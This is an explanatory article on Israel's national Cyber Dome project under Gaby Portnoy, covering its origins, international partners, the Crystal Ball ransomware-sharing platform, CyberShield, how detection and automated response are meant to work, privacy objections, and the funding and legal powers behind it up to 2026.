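# Gaby Portnoy and Israel's Cyber Dome

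## Portnoy's case for a national Cyber Dome, 2022 to 2024

The Cyber Dome is an Israeli government project to defend the country's civilian computer networks as a whole. The plan is to pool security data from many organisations, use artificial intelligence to find attacks in it, and coordinate warnings and responses nationally. Gaby Portnoy, a retired brigadier general from military intelligence, announced it on 28 June 2022, four months after he became head of the Israel National Cyber Directorate. He promoted it until he left the post in March 2025.

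The Directorate is a civilian agency in the Prime Minister's Office. *PM Netanyahu to appoint new head of the national cybersecurity agency* (Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) describes its job as civilian cyber defence, from policy and technology to daily operations. Solomon's *Prime minister appoints new cybersecurity chief* reported that it was formed by merging two older bodies. The first was the National Cyber Bureau, which the government set up in 2011. The second was an authority to protect the economy and civilian networks, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced in September 2014.

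The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had opposed this civilian route. According to Michael Raska's *Building a Cyber Iron Dome* (2014), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, the service argued that the state had to act proactively, while hackers were still organising, and that a bureau that collected no intelligence of its own could not do this. Portnoy later also called the civilian agency's project "proactive", but he meant something closer to catching attacks early inside Israeli networks.

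Before the Cyber Dome, the Directorate learned of attacks mainly through CERT-IL, its national incident team. IsraelDefense's *Fully Prepared to Face the Threats* describes a centre in Beersheba that operates around the clock, researching incidents, coordinating the response, watching for new threats and working with similar teams abroad. It also runs a free telephone hotline, 119, for anyone who suspects an attack. Yigal Unna, Portnoy's predecessor, called the hotline "a great sensor" because calls often bring the first signal of an attack, The Times of Israel's *Dial 119 for… hacker alert* reported. The hotline received 26,500 reports in 2025, according to CTech, but it depends on victims noticing that something is wrong and calling.

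Portnoy came to the job with more experience in intelligence and management than in network defence. He joined the army's Intelligence Corps in 1988 and served for over 30 years, according to Billington CyberSecurity Summit's biography, *Gaby Portnoy*. He was the corps' head of operations and commanded Unit 9900, which handles imagery intelligence. He then became an executive at a medical technology company. When Prime Minister Naftali Bennett picked him in February 2022, the post had been vacant for nearly seven weeks, and The Jerusalem Post noted that he had less of a cyber background than his two predecessors. Yossi Karadi, another career officer, succeeded him, according to JNS's *Yossi Karadi appointed as head of Israel’s National Cyber Directorate*.

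### The Iron Dome comparison

Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. A radar detects a launch and tracks the rocket, a control centre calculates where it will land, and a launcher fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens a protected area rather than open ground. Raska put the success rate at 90% in the Gaza war of summer 2014. For Israelis, the name therefore stands for a state system that protects civilians, who only have to take shelter, so it would appeal to an official promoting a national cyber project.

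The comparison with Iron Dome predates Portnoy. According to RSIS, an influential school of thought in Israel's cyber debate already wanted in 2014 to apply Iron Dome's early warning, active defence and central command to cyber defence. Portnoy at times took the comparison quite literally, telling The Jerusalem Post in mid-2023 that Israel was trying to build a cyber dome as effective as the original. That claim is hard to test because undetected cyberattacks go uncounted, whereas Iron Dome's operators can count the rockets they engage and see which ones get through.

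Cyber defense also differs from rocket defense in who owns the infrastructure. The state tracks rockets through its airspace with its own radar, but the Directorate owns none of the phone companies, cloud providers, foreign servers and hospital networks that a cyberattack passes through. Most of what Portnoy said about partners follows from this difference.

### The speeches

Portnoy first used the "dome" image for a regulation, before he had a project to apply it to. On 2 May 2022, he and the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, presented new security rules for telecoms companies, which Portnoy said would provide "a kind of an Iron Dome system". The rules required companies to plan for attacks, meet common standards and build monitoring that gives a real-time picture of their defences (Siegal 2022, *Israel orders telecoms to erect ‘cyber Iron Dome’*).

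Portnoy announced the national project eight weeks later at Cyber Week, the conference that the Directorate holds each year with Tel Aviv University, in his first public speech as director general. This was the project's start, although many accounts begin in 2023. IsraelDefense's *Israel is promoting “national Cyber Dome,” says cyber chief* (2022) gives his description in English as "a new big-data, AI, overall approach to proactive-defense". The dome would synchronise the detection, analysis and mitigation of threats across the country in real time. Israel National News, reporting the same speech, quoted him as calling it a flagship project for "predicting and stopping attacks".

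Along with the technology, Portnoy planned for the Directorate to look at whole sectors of the economy instead of single organisations, and to start from the civilian home front instead of the attacker. It would also extend protection methods reserved for critical infrastructure to more public and private bodies. He said Iran was now the "dominant rival" in cyberspace, alongside Hezbollah and Hamas, but he also listed proxies, criminal groups and lone individuals.

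In the speech, Portnoy described an ongoing effort "to keep the national cyberspace cleaner" (VentureBeat, 2022). This sounds more like routine cleaning than the missile defence the name suggests, and is probably the more realistic description. AI was central to the announcement, but the published accounts describe its role only in general terms and give no budget, timetable or test result.

The project was under construction by 31 January 2023, when Portnoy spoke at Cybertech, a trade conference in Tel Aviv. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From CyberTech Global 2023* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We are turning 'Cyber Dome' into a reality". He now spoke of more than one dome, asking the cyber chiefs of the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco, who shared the stage with him, to "build our cyber domes together", because working alone cost too much and achieved less.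 The last three countries had established ties with Israel under the Abraham Accords, which the US brokered in 2020. The JC's *Netanyahu* (2023) described the event as the first time that officials from the five governments had appeared on a stage together.

Portnoy's case for urgency rested on Iran. He told Tech Monitor (2023) that Iranian attacks on Israel had doubled in a year, and Lokmat Times' *Israel's cyber security chief blames Iran for cyberattacks* (2023) reported his charge of an "aggressive, orchestrated campaign". Hudi Zack, an Israeli security expert, made the technical argument for AI at the conference, predicting attacks so fast that no human could understand and answer them in time. That is the obvious reason to automate a national defence, so it is a little surprising that the reports of Portnoy's own speech do not mention him making this argument.

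At Cyber Week on 27 June 2023, Portnoy warned that anyone who attacked Israeli citizens online had to reckon with "the price he will pay", JNS's *Cyber-security czar* (2023) reported. He named people whom he linked to Iranian intelligence and to Hezbollah, blamed groups tied to Iran's intelligence ministry for a ransomware attack on the Technion, a university in Haifa, and praised US sanctions on two of the Iranians. Ynet (2023) noted that he did not mention Russia, though hackers linked to the Kremlin had also hit Israeli networks, and attributed the omission to the government's wish to keep good relations with Moscow. The White House's cyber director spoke after him and named both Russia and China.

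In that speech, Portnoy listed the Cyber Dome among the year's work and said it was expanding. The Jewish Press filled out its June 2023 coverage with sentences about the dome that match the 2022 speech word for word, which may have helped to spread the later starting date.

Portnoy's next Cybertech speech, on 9 April 2024, focused on the war. Hamas had attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and the Directorate had switched to emergency operations the same day. *Israel Cyber Chief on the Cyber Dimension* (Kogosowski, 2024) reported that Portnoy had three worries: more intense attacks, closer work between Iran and its proxies (Hezbollah above all), and larger campaigns to sway public opinion. He showed names and photographs of six members of Black Shadow, a hacking group that he tied to Iran's intelligence ministry and to an attack on Ziv hospital in northern Israel. He ended on the need to fight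 "cyberterrorism" together. Kogosowski's account mentions neither AI nor the Cyber Dome. News reports are selective, so Portnoy may have mentioned both, but evidently neither stood out to a listener.

The dome was still unfinished that spring, when Aviram Atzaba, the Directorate's head of international cooperation, spoke to the AFP news agency. Hürriyet Daily News ran the story under the headline *Israel builds 'cyber dome' against Iran's hackers*.

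At Cyber Week in June 2024 Portnoy called for an international front that would defend jointly against Iran and hold it accountable for the damage it caused. He argued that Iran also hacked countries that considered themselves its allies. He defined the Cyber Dome's role more exactly than before. IsraelDefense's *Israel's Cyber Chief* describes it as the national layer, above cloud-based monitoring centres for sectors and single organisations, such as CyberShield, which the Directorate was developing. This layered plan is more modest and more believable than a single dome over everything. After he left office he compared the Cyber Dome to Israel's air defences, in which Iron Dome is one of several systems that each stop a different kind of missile.

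### What the partners were to bring

In the mid-2023 interview, Portnoy divided the problem into three colours. Red stood for Israel's enemies, blue for the assets it had to protect no matter what, and white for the global internet, where attackers hide their tools on other countries' servers before using them. The Directorate can act on blue itself, but it needs intelligence services for red, and companies and foreign governments for white.

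At home, the security bodies were meant to supply knowledge of the attackers and the means to disrupt them. Portnoy said in June 2023 that Israel's security community knew Iran's operations "inside out" and was working against them. Deciding which body would do what took longer. In an interview with The Jerusalem Post after he stepped down in 2025, he said that the Shin Bet and the army had each needed to define its speciality, since the Directorate "can't do it alone".

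Portnoy wanted access and visibility from private companies. The largest ones, such as Microsoft and Google, see attacks across the world, and he said Israel should treat cooperation with them "as like cooperation with countries". With ordinary Israeli organisations the issue was trust, since a firm that has just lost its data may not want government staff inside its network. To show that trust helps, he compared two victims of cyberattacks. The Technion worked willingly with the authorities and recovered in three weeks, while Hillel Yaffe hospital, where cooperation was weaker and involuntary, took several months. This is weak evidence, because the attacks were different and a hospital may be harder to restore than a university, but it explains why he preferred persuasion to compulsion where possible.

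The United States was the most established foreign partner. Robert Silvers, then an undersecretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said at Cybertech 2023 that his department and the Directorate already exchanged timely information on incidents, threats and countermeasures. They also shared lessons and expertise on cloud, shipping and aviation security, according to The Media Line's *We Are Expanding the Abraham Accords to Cybersecurity* (2023). The United States could also impose sanctions that carried far more weight than Israel's. By 2025 the Trump administration was cutting US cyber agencies. Portnoy said of the cuts, "It hurts everyone", though he thought American companies could make up some of the loss.

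Israel's cooperation with the Emirates had at least one practical result. Mohamed al-Kuwaiti, the Emirati cyber chief, said in June 2023 that Israel had just helped his country repel a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers flood a site with traffic until it fails. His account is better evidence than most because his government received the help. However, this was one state helping another, which did not require a regional dome. Al-Kuwaiti also said that Israeli companies were helping the Emirates build or extend their own "cyber dome".

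Cooperation with Bahrain and Morocco produced fewer visible results. Portnoy met their officials regularly, and to illustrate how trust grew, he described checking the Morocco–Spain World Cup score on his phone for a Moroccan counterpart who was too polite to look. Bahrain's cyber chief, Salman bin Mohammed al-Khalifa, told Cyber Week in 2023 that the partners had built trust and now wanted "to see this trust in action". A joint regional dome, with shared detection and a coordinated response, remained a proposal.

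### Crystal Ball

Crystal Ball is the part of the foreign programme that was built. It is an online platform where governments share information about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and other attacks. The platform belongs to the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of states that the White House convened. Israel and the Emirates led the initiative's team on information-sharing technology, and Israel's government announced the platform on 28 June 2023, as Al-Monitor (2023) reported.

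A member government can use the platform to post and look up technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses and files a hacking group uses, along with analysis of the group itself. If one country has seen an attack, others can search their own networks for the same traces. According to FDD's *Cooperation Between Israel and Its Neighbors Can Defeat Shared Cyber Threats* (2023), a brief from a Washington research institute, the platform drew on technology from Microsoft, the Israeli arms maker Rafael and the Abu Dhabi security firm CPX. The builders had finished a first round of tests by May 2023. They planned to admit the other Abraham Accords states first, then the rest of the initiative's 37 members.

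The system was described as "launched" in June 2023, but a week later IsraelDefense's *Israel, UAE Part of Global Anti-Ransomware Platform* (2023) reported that Microsoft Israel was still setting it up. In May 2024, The Jewish Press (2024) reported another announcement, by which time the initiative had grown to 60 partners. According to Nordot, just over ten were actively sharing, and the others were to join by the end of that year.

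In 2025 Portnoy said that 33 countries were actively sharing, up from 13, and that 70 were on the platform passively, up from 40. The builders had met their target if passive members count, and were about halfway there if only active ones do. These are the former director's own numbers, and they measure membership, not how much members post or whether anyone has stopped an attack because of it. He also said that Israel and the Emirates had taken ownership of the project once support from the United States, its original sponsor, became doubtful.

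Crystal Ball is separate from the Cyber Dome. Governments choose what to put on it, and it does not monitor Israeli networks. Portnoy presented the two side by side, and he hoped more broadly to link national systems. In 2025 he said he had a "vision" of helping other countries build domes and of coordinating them "among the democracies of the world". He also wanted a Middle Eastern coalition, ideally including Saudi Arabia, modelled on the one that had helped to stop Iran's missiles in 2024.

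Neither network exists, and they would have different members. An alliance of democracies would exclude the Emirates, Portnoy's closest partner in practice, while a regional coalition against Iran would consist mostly of monarchies.

### Other things called a cyber dome

Several Israeli projects have the same name or a similar one. The day before Portnoy's speech in June 2023, the head of the Shin Bet, Ronen Bar, told the same conference that his service was developing an "Iron Dome" in cyberspace. He said the project was at an early stage and already involved cooperation with several countries. In the published excerpts, he did not explain how it related to the Directorate's project. Netanyahu had also promised an Iron Dome in cyberspace that January, in a video address to Cybertech that mentioned training and an army computer science school.

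Portnoy's Cyber Dome is most often confused with a military exercise of the same name, also written CyberDome, which the Israeli army holds with US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force. The exercise is older than Portnoy's project. Israel National News' *IDF* (2026) dates the first round to 2015, and Lappin (2020), in *IDF Strengthens Cyber-Defense Coordination With US Cyber Command*, reported on the fourth, in November 2019. The seventh took place in December 2022, when the Directorate's dome was six months old, and U.S. Army's *U.S., Israeli cyber forces build partnership, interoperability during exercise Cyber Dome VII* lists only military teams and their civilian staff among the participants. The army branch involved is called the J6 and Cyber Defense Directorate, which adds to the confusion. JNS illustrated its report on Karadi's appointment to the civilian Directorate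 with a photograph of the ninth military exercise.

The eleventh round of the joint drill, which the army announced on 29 November 2026, was the first to use AI, both in the defenders' tools and in the attacks they faced, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF and US military hold joint cyber defense drill integrating AI*. About 50 specialists from each country spent a week at a classified American site defending against a team of live attackers. An Israeli commander said in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US joint cyber drill focused on new Iranian AI hacks* that the scenarios focused on AI-enabled attacks by Iran and its proxies, and that the two militaries had built an AI tool together for the drill to identify and neutralise attacks and analyse them afterwards. The tool was built for a military exercise, so its use there is not evidence that the Directorate's civilian system works.

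## How the Cyber Dome is meant to work

Only an outline of the Cyber Dome is public. According to *From Iron Dome to Cyber Dome*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, there are "no definite details" about its mechanism and tools. The main official statement is the national cyber security strategy that the Directorate published in February 2025, a month before Portnoy left. Its Goal 4.2 is a Cyber Dome with "a whole host of advanced capabilities" and "a swifter response". Shay Shabtai's *Analysis and Recommendations for Israel’s New National Cyber Strategy* (2025) lists this among the goals that the Directorate still had to clarify before it could set priorities. Shabtai, a reserve colonel and security consultant, had discussed the strategy with the Directorate beforehand.

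Goal 4.2 belongs to the goals on "joint security", the work that government and other sectors do together. A separate goal, 6.1, covers the "response to attackers", which Shabtai takes to mean national operations against hackers and the states or groups behind them. The Dome therefore seems meant to find attacks and help the targets deal with them, but not to strike back.

### From logs to a national picture

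Israel's cyber defences were for a long time "local efforts that were not connected", Atzaba told AFP in May 2024. If the same hackers tried to break into a bank and then a hospital, each would see only the attack on itself. The Dome puts all the sources "into a large data pool", so that the Directorate can see them together and organise a national response.

Logs probably make up most of the pool. A log entry might record that an account signed in at 3:02 a.m. from a particular internet address, and a large organisation can produce millions of entries a day. The Directorate also runs scanners, which Atzaba said continuously check Israeli cyberspace for weak points so that the Directorate can tell the owners how to fix them. Such a scanner typically contacts a machine over the internet, identifies the software running on it, and compares the version with a list of known flaws. It can therefore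 check organisations that send the Directorate no data.

Volunteers also find weak points. The Israel National Cyber Directorate counted 1,207 reports from security researchers in its 2024 summary, *סיכום שנה 2024*, and said it took three days on average to close one. Attackers were often faster, and the Directorate said they were exploiting newly published flaws within hours.

The intelligence comes from other services. In The Week's *How Israel is planning for hybrid wars of the future*, Portnoy described the army, Mossad and Shin Bet units that follow hackers abroad as an "orchestra" that works outside, while the Directorate "does the internal work". For example, these units might alert the Directorate to the address of a server that an Iranian group has just begun to use. The Directorate could then search the pool for any Israeli network that has been in contact with that server.

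Pooling threat information is worthwhile because attackers reuse their methods. *CyberShield*, a post by a Google security executive (Doerr, 2023), argues that hackers use the same methods on one organisation after another until enough organisations have learned to block them. Google sells software for this, but the argument is sound, and Crystal Ball is based on the same idea.

CyberShield, which the Directorate built with Google, is the most developed part of the Dome. It uses Google's Chronicle platform, which collects and searches security data, and has three tiers: single organisations, monitoring centres for whole sectors, and a national centre. In the version Google offers to governments, which may differ in detail from Israel's, organisations continuously send data up the tiers, and national analysts search it and send new detection rules back down. The Directorate wrote in its 2024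 summary that the system had become operational that year, with nearly 60 organisations from vital sectors connected.

That is a small share of the organisations that matter. *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* (2026), the State Comptroller of Israel's audit of how the state prepared for cyberattacks and coped with them during the war, reports that the eight sectoral cyber units guide thousands of organisations, several hundred of which count as vital. Hundreds more vital bodies and hundreds of thousands of ordinary businesses have no unit to guide them. Scanners and public warnings can reach some of these, but CyberShield cannot monitor the internal network of an organisation that has not joined.

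The national tier is the NSOC. A security operations centre, or SOC, is where analysts watch a network for signs of attack, and the NSOC is meant to do this for the whole country by combining the Dome's data with reports from the sector centres. The Israel National Cyber Directorate's 2024 summary describes it as serving seven sectors, including finance, energy and communications, with automated tools and senior analysts who study incoming data and assemble a national picture. In the foreword, however, Portnoy still listed the "vision" of the Cyber Dome among the challenges for 2025. By the Directorate's account, the scanners, CyberShield and part of the NSOC were running by the end of 2024, but the single data pool for the whole country was still a goal.

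### Warnings and response

The best-documented step is the warning. The Directorate issued 736 alerts in 2024, twice as many as the year before, and sent 518 of them to specific organisations based on findings from its own monitoring. In 2025 it issued 2,480, of which 2,304 went to specific organisations, according to a 2026 interview with Karadi in The Jerusalem Post. Warning organisations directly is a change from waiting for victims to call the hotline, because the recipients did not necessarily know that anyone was attacking them. The fourfold rise in targeted warnings could reflect better detection, more attacks or both, and the counts do not show how many warnings were correct or how many led anyone to act.

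A small firm with no security staff can do little with a warning. The Directorate therefore runs a separate project, TITAN, through which it quickly passes technical information to 16 companies that monitor networks for paying clients. These companies can act on the information for thousands of organisations, most of which will never connect to CyberShield.

The pooled data should also make threat hunting easier. When analysts learn of a new trace that attackers leave, they can search old logs for it and find intruders who got in before anyone knew to look for it. Google says it aims to keep a threat from spreading "beyond the first infection", so this approach may not protect the first victim.

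The Directorate reports in most detail on a fairly routine kind of disruption, taking down phishing operations, which use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. It acted against 4,491 of these operations in 2024 and took five hours on average to get one offline. It has less control inside an organisation's own network. The State Comptroller of Israel notes that each organisation is responsible for handling an attack on its own premises, and that most are free to ignore the Directorate's recommendations even during a serious attack. A government bill would let the Directorate's head give urgent instructions in severe cases, according to the law firm Gornitzky (2026).

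### What is known about the AI

The Directorate says CyberShield uses AI to detect and respond to incidents automatically. Google lists AI among the features of Chronicle, along with automation, analytics and threat intelligence. A reporter from The Week who visited CERT-IL's war rooms in Beersheba found that young analysts at screens filled half of the space and the other half ran on machine learning, which scans incoming data for anomalies.

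Anomaly detection usually means that a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. A payroll clerk's account that suddenly copied thousands of files at night would stand out even if the attacker used no known malicious software, but so would a clerk working late before an audit. The usefulness of such a system depends largely on how often it confuses the two, and none of these sources gives an error rate. They also don't specify which models the Directorate uses, what data it trained them on, or which responses go ahead without a person's approval. The Directorate reported that CyberShield had helped to spot and stop 97 attempted attacks on vital organisations, but it didn't report the number of false alarms.

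Some press accounts fill this gap with other agencies' technology. The Week called the army's generative AI platforms the "secret" of Portnoy's project, and discussed the Shin Bet's AI and CERT-IL's war rooms as if they were one system. MP-IDSA repeated the claim about the army. In The Week's article, Portnoy himself said only that the Directorate received alerts from these bodies and learned from them, which it could do without owning their AI. Tel Aviv University's account of the June 2023 conference also mentions Puzzle, an AI system that Rafael helped to develop, but Puzzle analyses visual data among other things, and it is doubtful that it has anything to do with network logs.

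### Stopping attacks automatically

In his exit interview with The Jerusalem Post, Portnoy said the aim was for defenders to detect a threat inside an organisation's network and "stop it automatically". CyberShield's automatic "response" could be anything from opening a file for an analyst to cutting a server off the network, and the second would give the program much more power.

Automation allows a faster response, which matters because an intruder who arrives at the start of a holiday weekend may finish before anyone reads the alarm. The main argument against it is that when malicious events are rare, even an accurate system can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate of the Dome's performance, that a system examines 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. If it catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm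 on only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real.

If the system blocked everything it flagged, it would interrupt legitimate work about every nine seconds, all day, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks. Better detection would hardly help, since the system misses only one malicious event. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

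In theory, requiring two sources to agree can do this. The table assumes that the second source also catches 99% of malicious events and that an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm.

| When the system raises an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Analyst hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source flags the event | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 840 |
| Two sources flag it, with unrelated errors | 98 | 10 | 91% | 9 |
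| Two sources flag it, and the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% | 92 |

Human review would take over a hundred people working eight-hour shifts with one source, but only one or two people with two good sources. The third row is probably more realistic, because harmless but unusual activity, such as a technician updating servers at midnight, tends to look suspicious to every tool. An intelligence tip about a particular hostile server would be a better second source than another program reading the same logs, because its mistakes have different causes. But it would miss every attacker that the intelligence services have not noticed.

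The example understates how well the Dome could detect attacks in one respect, because it counts single events and a real intrusion usually produces many. If an attack leaves ten separate traces and the system has an even chance of catching each one, it will miss all ten in only about one attack in a thousand. Operators can therefore set a much stricter threshold, which misses many single events but still catches most intrusions, with far fewer false alarms. Pooling data across organisations helps further, because an attacker who goes undetected at one hospital may be detected at the next.

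All this suggests automating only some blocking actions. Cutting a connection to a server that several sources have tied to hackers causes little disruption, and an operator can reverse it in seconds. Disconnecting a hospital's laboratory system because of one anomaly could harm patients, so a person should decide, even though the delay gives an intruder more time.

Central control also creates a risk. When The Jerusalem Post asked Portnoy what a cyber version of 7 October might look like, he pointed to 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide and temporarily shut down 14 Israeli hospitals and four major banks. No attacker was involved. The company had automated too much of its checking of routine updates, and its software ran so deep in customers' machines that a small error stopped them from restarting.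 A national system that could push a blocking rule to every vital organisation at once could fail in much the same way.

### How far the Iron Dome comparison holds

Atzaba said that the Cyber Dome "functions like the Iron Dome against rockets". The comparison is fair in outline, since both systems collect data from sensors, work out what is dangerous and respond. But false alarms are a far worse problem in a computer network, because a hacker with a stolen password looks very much like an employee, while few harmless objects look like a rocket in flight.

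Iron Dome also saves interceptors by ignoring rockets that will land in open fields. The sectoral cyber units do something similar when they grade organisations A, B or C by importance, and with limited staff they have little choice. But unlike a rocket landing in a field, a break-in at an unimportant supplier can lead to harm elsewhere, because hackers often use such a supplier's connections to reach a more important target, such as a hospital or a ministry.

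The Cyber Dome differs most from Iron Dome in the last step. Iron Dome's crew fires its own interceptor, but the Directorate mostly sends a message, so the outcome depends on whether the recipient reads it and knows how to act on it.

Portnoy's comparison with layered air defence is more accurate. He told The Jerusalem Post that the Directorate uses a mix of tools, just as the air force has Arrow for long-range ballistic missiles, David's Sling for medium-range threats and Iron Dome for short-range rockets. In cyber defence, the layers run from an organisation's own security software up to the NSOC. But the upper layers depend heavily on data from below, and when all three share a blind spot they give less protection than the comparison suggests. For example, if a hospital does not log activity on an old server, neither its sector's centre nor the NSOC can detect an intruder there.

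An old rule, repeated in Karadi's interview with The Jerusalem Post, is that a defender has to succeed every time and a hacker only once. Iron Dome misses some rockets too, but each does its damage once, whereas an intruder can stay for months. However, a cyber defender can use the lessons from a miss to protect others the same day. The traces of an attack on one hospital can help to protect all the rest, while a rocket that hits Sderot does nothing to protect Haifa. In Doerr's post, Portnoy used a better image than a dome when he said that the partnership with Google would help to build "cyber immunity". Like cyber defence, vaccination exposes defenders to a known threat, leaves some people unprotected and does more good as more people take part.

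### Traffic without content

A system that collects logs from hospitals, banks and ministries could reveal a lot about ordinary people. Portnoy said the Directorate sees only "certain technological logs", which he likened to seeing that there are many cars in a traffic jam without seeing who is in them. He meant metadata, which is data about a communication rather than its content. For example, the Directorate might see that a clinic's computer sent a large file abroad at midnight, but it would not open the file.

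This limit matters little for much of the work, because defenders can spot many attacks from the timing, volume and destination of traffic. Portnoy had also criticised earlier directors for demanding too much access to companies' networks. He preferred to give companies information first and ask for access later, if at all.

The strongest objection is that metadata becomes revealing once someone collects enough of it. Unlike one glance at a traffic jam, a year's record of every car's journeys would show where each driver lives, works and sees a doctor, and matching a car to a name would be easy. Logs can contain account names and addresses that make people online just as easy to identify. The Cyber Dome would bring together a mass of unclassified information, and Israel's strategy addresses a version of this problem. In Shabtai's summary, goal 3.3 calls for a second perspective on data protection,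 alongside that of the privacy authority, because of what someone could learn from such a mass.

According to Lawfare, opponents of a 2018 draft cyber bill thought it had weak safeguards over what the Directorate could do on private computers, and they worried about how its work would connect with that of law enforcement agencies. The second concern matters a lot for a data pool, because police and intelligence officers could use it for purposes unrelated to stopping hackers. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Israel’s Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things* went further and questioned whether the state needed new powers at all. It argued that companies had generally cooperated in a crisis, so compelling them put "significant and unjustified pressure" on the privacy of people whose data they held. It made this argument even though the bill it examined limited how the state could use and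 keep private data and metadata.

The 2026 bill has had a warmer reception. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz of the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre that had opposed the 2018 draft, reviewed the new bill in *תזכיר חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו* (2026). They called its framework balanced because it leaves most supervision to each sector's regulator and does not turn the Directorate into a "super-regulator". They still wanted the Directorate to be more open about its work so that the public could trust it. Global Law Experts, a legal information site, reports that the bill also limits how long the state may keep data and adds privacy safeguards.

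That last reply answers only part of the objection. The safeguards it describes cover information that officials gather while investigating an incident, but the Dome is meant to collect logs all the time, mostly from networks that have had no incident. In their interviews, neither Portnoy nor Atzaba said how long the Directorate keeps those logs or whether the police and the Shin Bet may search them. Clear rules on both would answer the objection better than the promise not to read content.

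## Funding, powers and results up to 2026

No public figure exists for what the Cyber Dome has cost or will cost. AFP reported in May 2024 that the Directorate does not disclose its overall budget, staff numbers or computing resources either. More is known about the finances of the sectoral cyber units, which the Dome depends on as its main link to hospitals, power companies and other vital organisations.

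When the government ordered ministries to set up these units in February 2015, it planned for five staff in a large unit, three in a medium one and one in a small one. According to the State Comptroller of Israel, the Directorate was to pay for the posts for two years, up to 500,000 shekels a year each, and then half the cost for three more. After that the subsidy ended. The Directorate said finance officials told it in every budget discussion that it could not fund other ministries. The Finance Ministry's budget department answered that the subsidy had always been a temporary incentive, and that each ministry should pay for its own sector. The auditors found a "significant functional weakness" in some of the units. One ministry told them it had the power to give cyber instructions but no suitable budget for the work. The Directorate had drawn up updated staffing recommendations by 2024 but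 had not sent them to the units.

Portnoy made an economic case for spending more. In October 2024 he put the damage from cyberattacks at about 12 billion shekels in a year without war, and said that closing the gaps in the country's defences could cut this by up to half. Both figures are the Directorate's own. He did not say what closing the gaps would cost, so the figures do not show whether the spending would pay for itself.

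### Deployment after Portnoy

In a second decision of February 2015, the government ordered the Directorate to create a national infrastructure for detecting, investigating and warning of attacks and for sharing information about them. That order already covered much of what Portnoy announced as the Cyber Dome in 2022. His announcement added AI and the name.

The February 2025 strategy, which runs to 2028, still listed the Dome as a goal, although CyberShield and part of the NSOC were already running. Yossi Karadi took over that May, two months after Portnoy left. The clearest sign of growth since then is the number of warnings, which more than tripled in 2025. However, the number of warnings is a better measure of activity than of coverage, because the Directorate can send more of them by scanning networks from outside, without connecting any new networks.

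The State Comptroller of Israel found that sectoral units made little use of the national tools and services that the Directorate promoted in 2022 and 2023, because some didn't suit them and they had never heard of others. The Directorate had not involved the units in working out what they needed. The units and the Directorate also had different lists of the most vital organisations. The Directorate blamed the units for not reporting changes to the lists, and said that it showed them its products at every meeting and included them in trials. By November 2025, at least one sector was using one of the Directorate's projects and had begun to use a new component of it. Another sector praised the effort but asked to be consulted earlier.

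In July 2025, Shabtai's main recommendation for carrying out the new strategy was to strengthen the Directorate so that it could become the leading body in the field. He disclosed that he had helped with the thinking behind the strategy, and someone who had worked with the Directorate could be expected to want it stronger. But the comptroller, who had no such tie and often criticized the Directorate harshly, also wanted it to have more authority. Shabtai also noted one of the strategy's lessons from the war, that the human factor makes it impossible to prevent surprises. This is much more cautious than Portnoy's 2022 promise of "predicting and stopping attacks".

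### Who has to obey

Most of the organisations that the Dome is meant to protect can ignore the Directorate. The State Comptroller of Israel divides them into five groups:

| Group | Number | Who guides their cyber defence | Is the guidance binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical state infrastructure | A few dozen | The Directorate or the Shin Bet | Yes, by law |
| Ministries and their agencies | A few dozen | The government's own cyber defence unit | Yes, by government decision |
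| Organisations in a supervised sector | Thousands | A sectoral cyber unit | Depends on the unit, and some have no powers |
| Vital organisations outside those sectors | Hundreds | Nobody | No |
| Other businesses | Hundreds of thousands | Nobody | No |

Privacy law does apply to all of them. Since August 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority has been able to fine them up to 320,000 shekels for each breach of the data security rules. A shop can therefore be fined for failing to protect its customer list, but it does not have to follow the Directorate's advice while that list is being stolen.

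The war produced one exception, for companies that host data or provide digital services. Hackers who break into one of these companies can reach many of its clients. Before the war, the companies had no duty to meet a cyber defence standard, and the Directorate said that some did not cooperate with it even during an attack. Emergency regulations took effect on 8 November 2023, and a temporary law replaced them on 6 December. The law allows the Directorate, the Shin Bet and the Defence Ministry's security department to give these companies binding instructions, but only during a severe attack as the law defines it. The agencies must report each use of this power to the attorney general and to a Knesset committee.

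The Directorate said that by April 2024 it had not needed to use these powers, because the law's existence had already changed how companies behaved. This is plausible, since a company has less reason to refuse if it knows it can be compelled. By the end of August 2024, the Directorate had reported several cases in which companies received binding instructions. The Knesset first passed the law for seven months, then extended it to 31 March 2025 and again to 17 November 2025, the last extension the comptroller records. While in force, the law covered only one kind of company, and only in emergencies, and it gave the Directorate no general power to make a hospital or a factory share its logs.

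A permanent law has taken much longer. The 2018 draft never became law. In August 2021 the government gave a team of officials 180 days to recommend new rules. The team met four times in 2022 and stopped that July, when its chairman left his post ahead of an early election. In June 2023 Netanyahu asked a new team for a first recommendation within six weeks, and officials planned to publish a draft that December, but the war interrupted the work. In January 2024 he gave the Directorate three months to submit one. It circulated a text among ministries in March and a revised one in November, but by June 2025 the ministries had not settled their disputes or set a timetable.

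The Directorate said the two main obstacles were money and finding common ground among 14 regulators with different needs. Israel's National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, said it had not discussed the subject with him since June 2023. The Directorate had compared Israel with Britain, Germany, Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, and found Israel well behind. Those countries generally require vital organisations to report significant attacks and maintain a proper level of defence.

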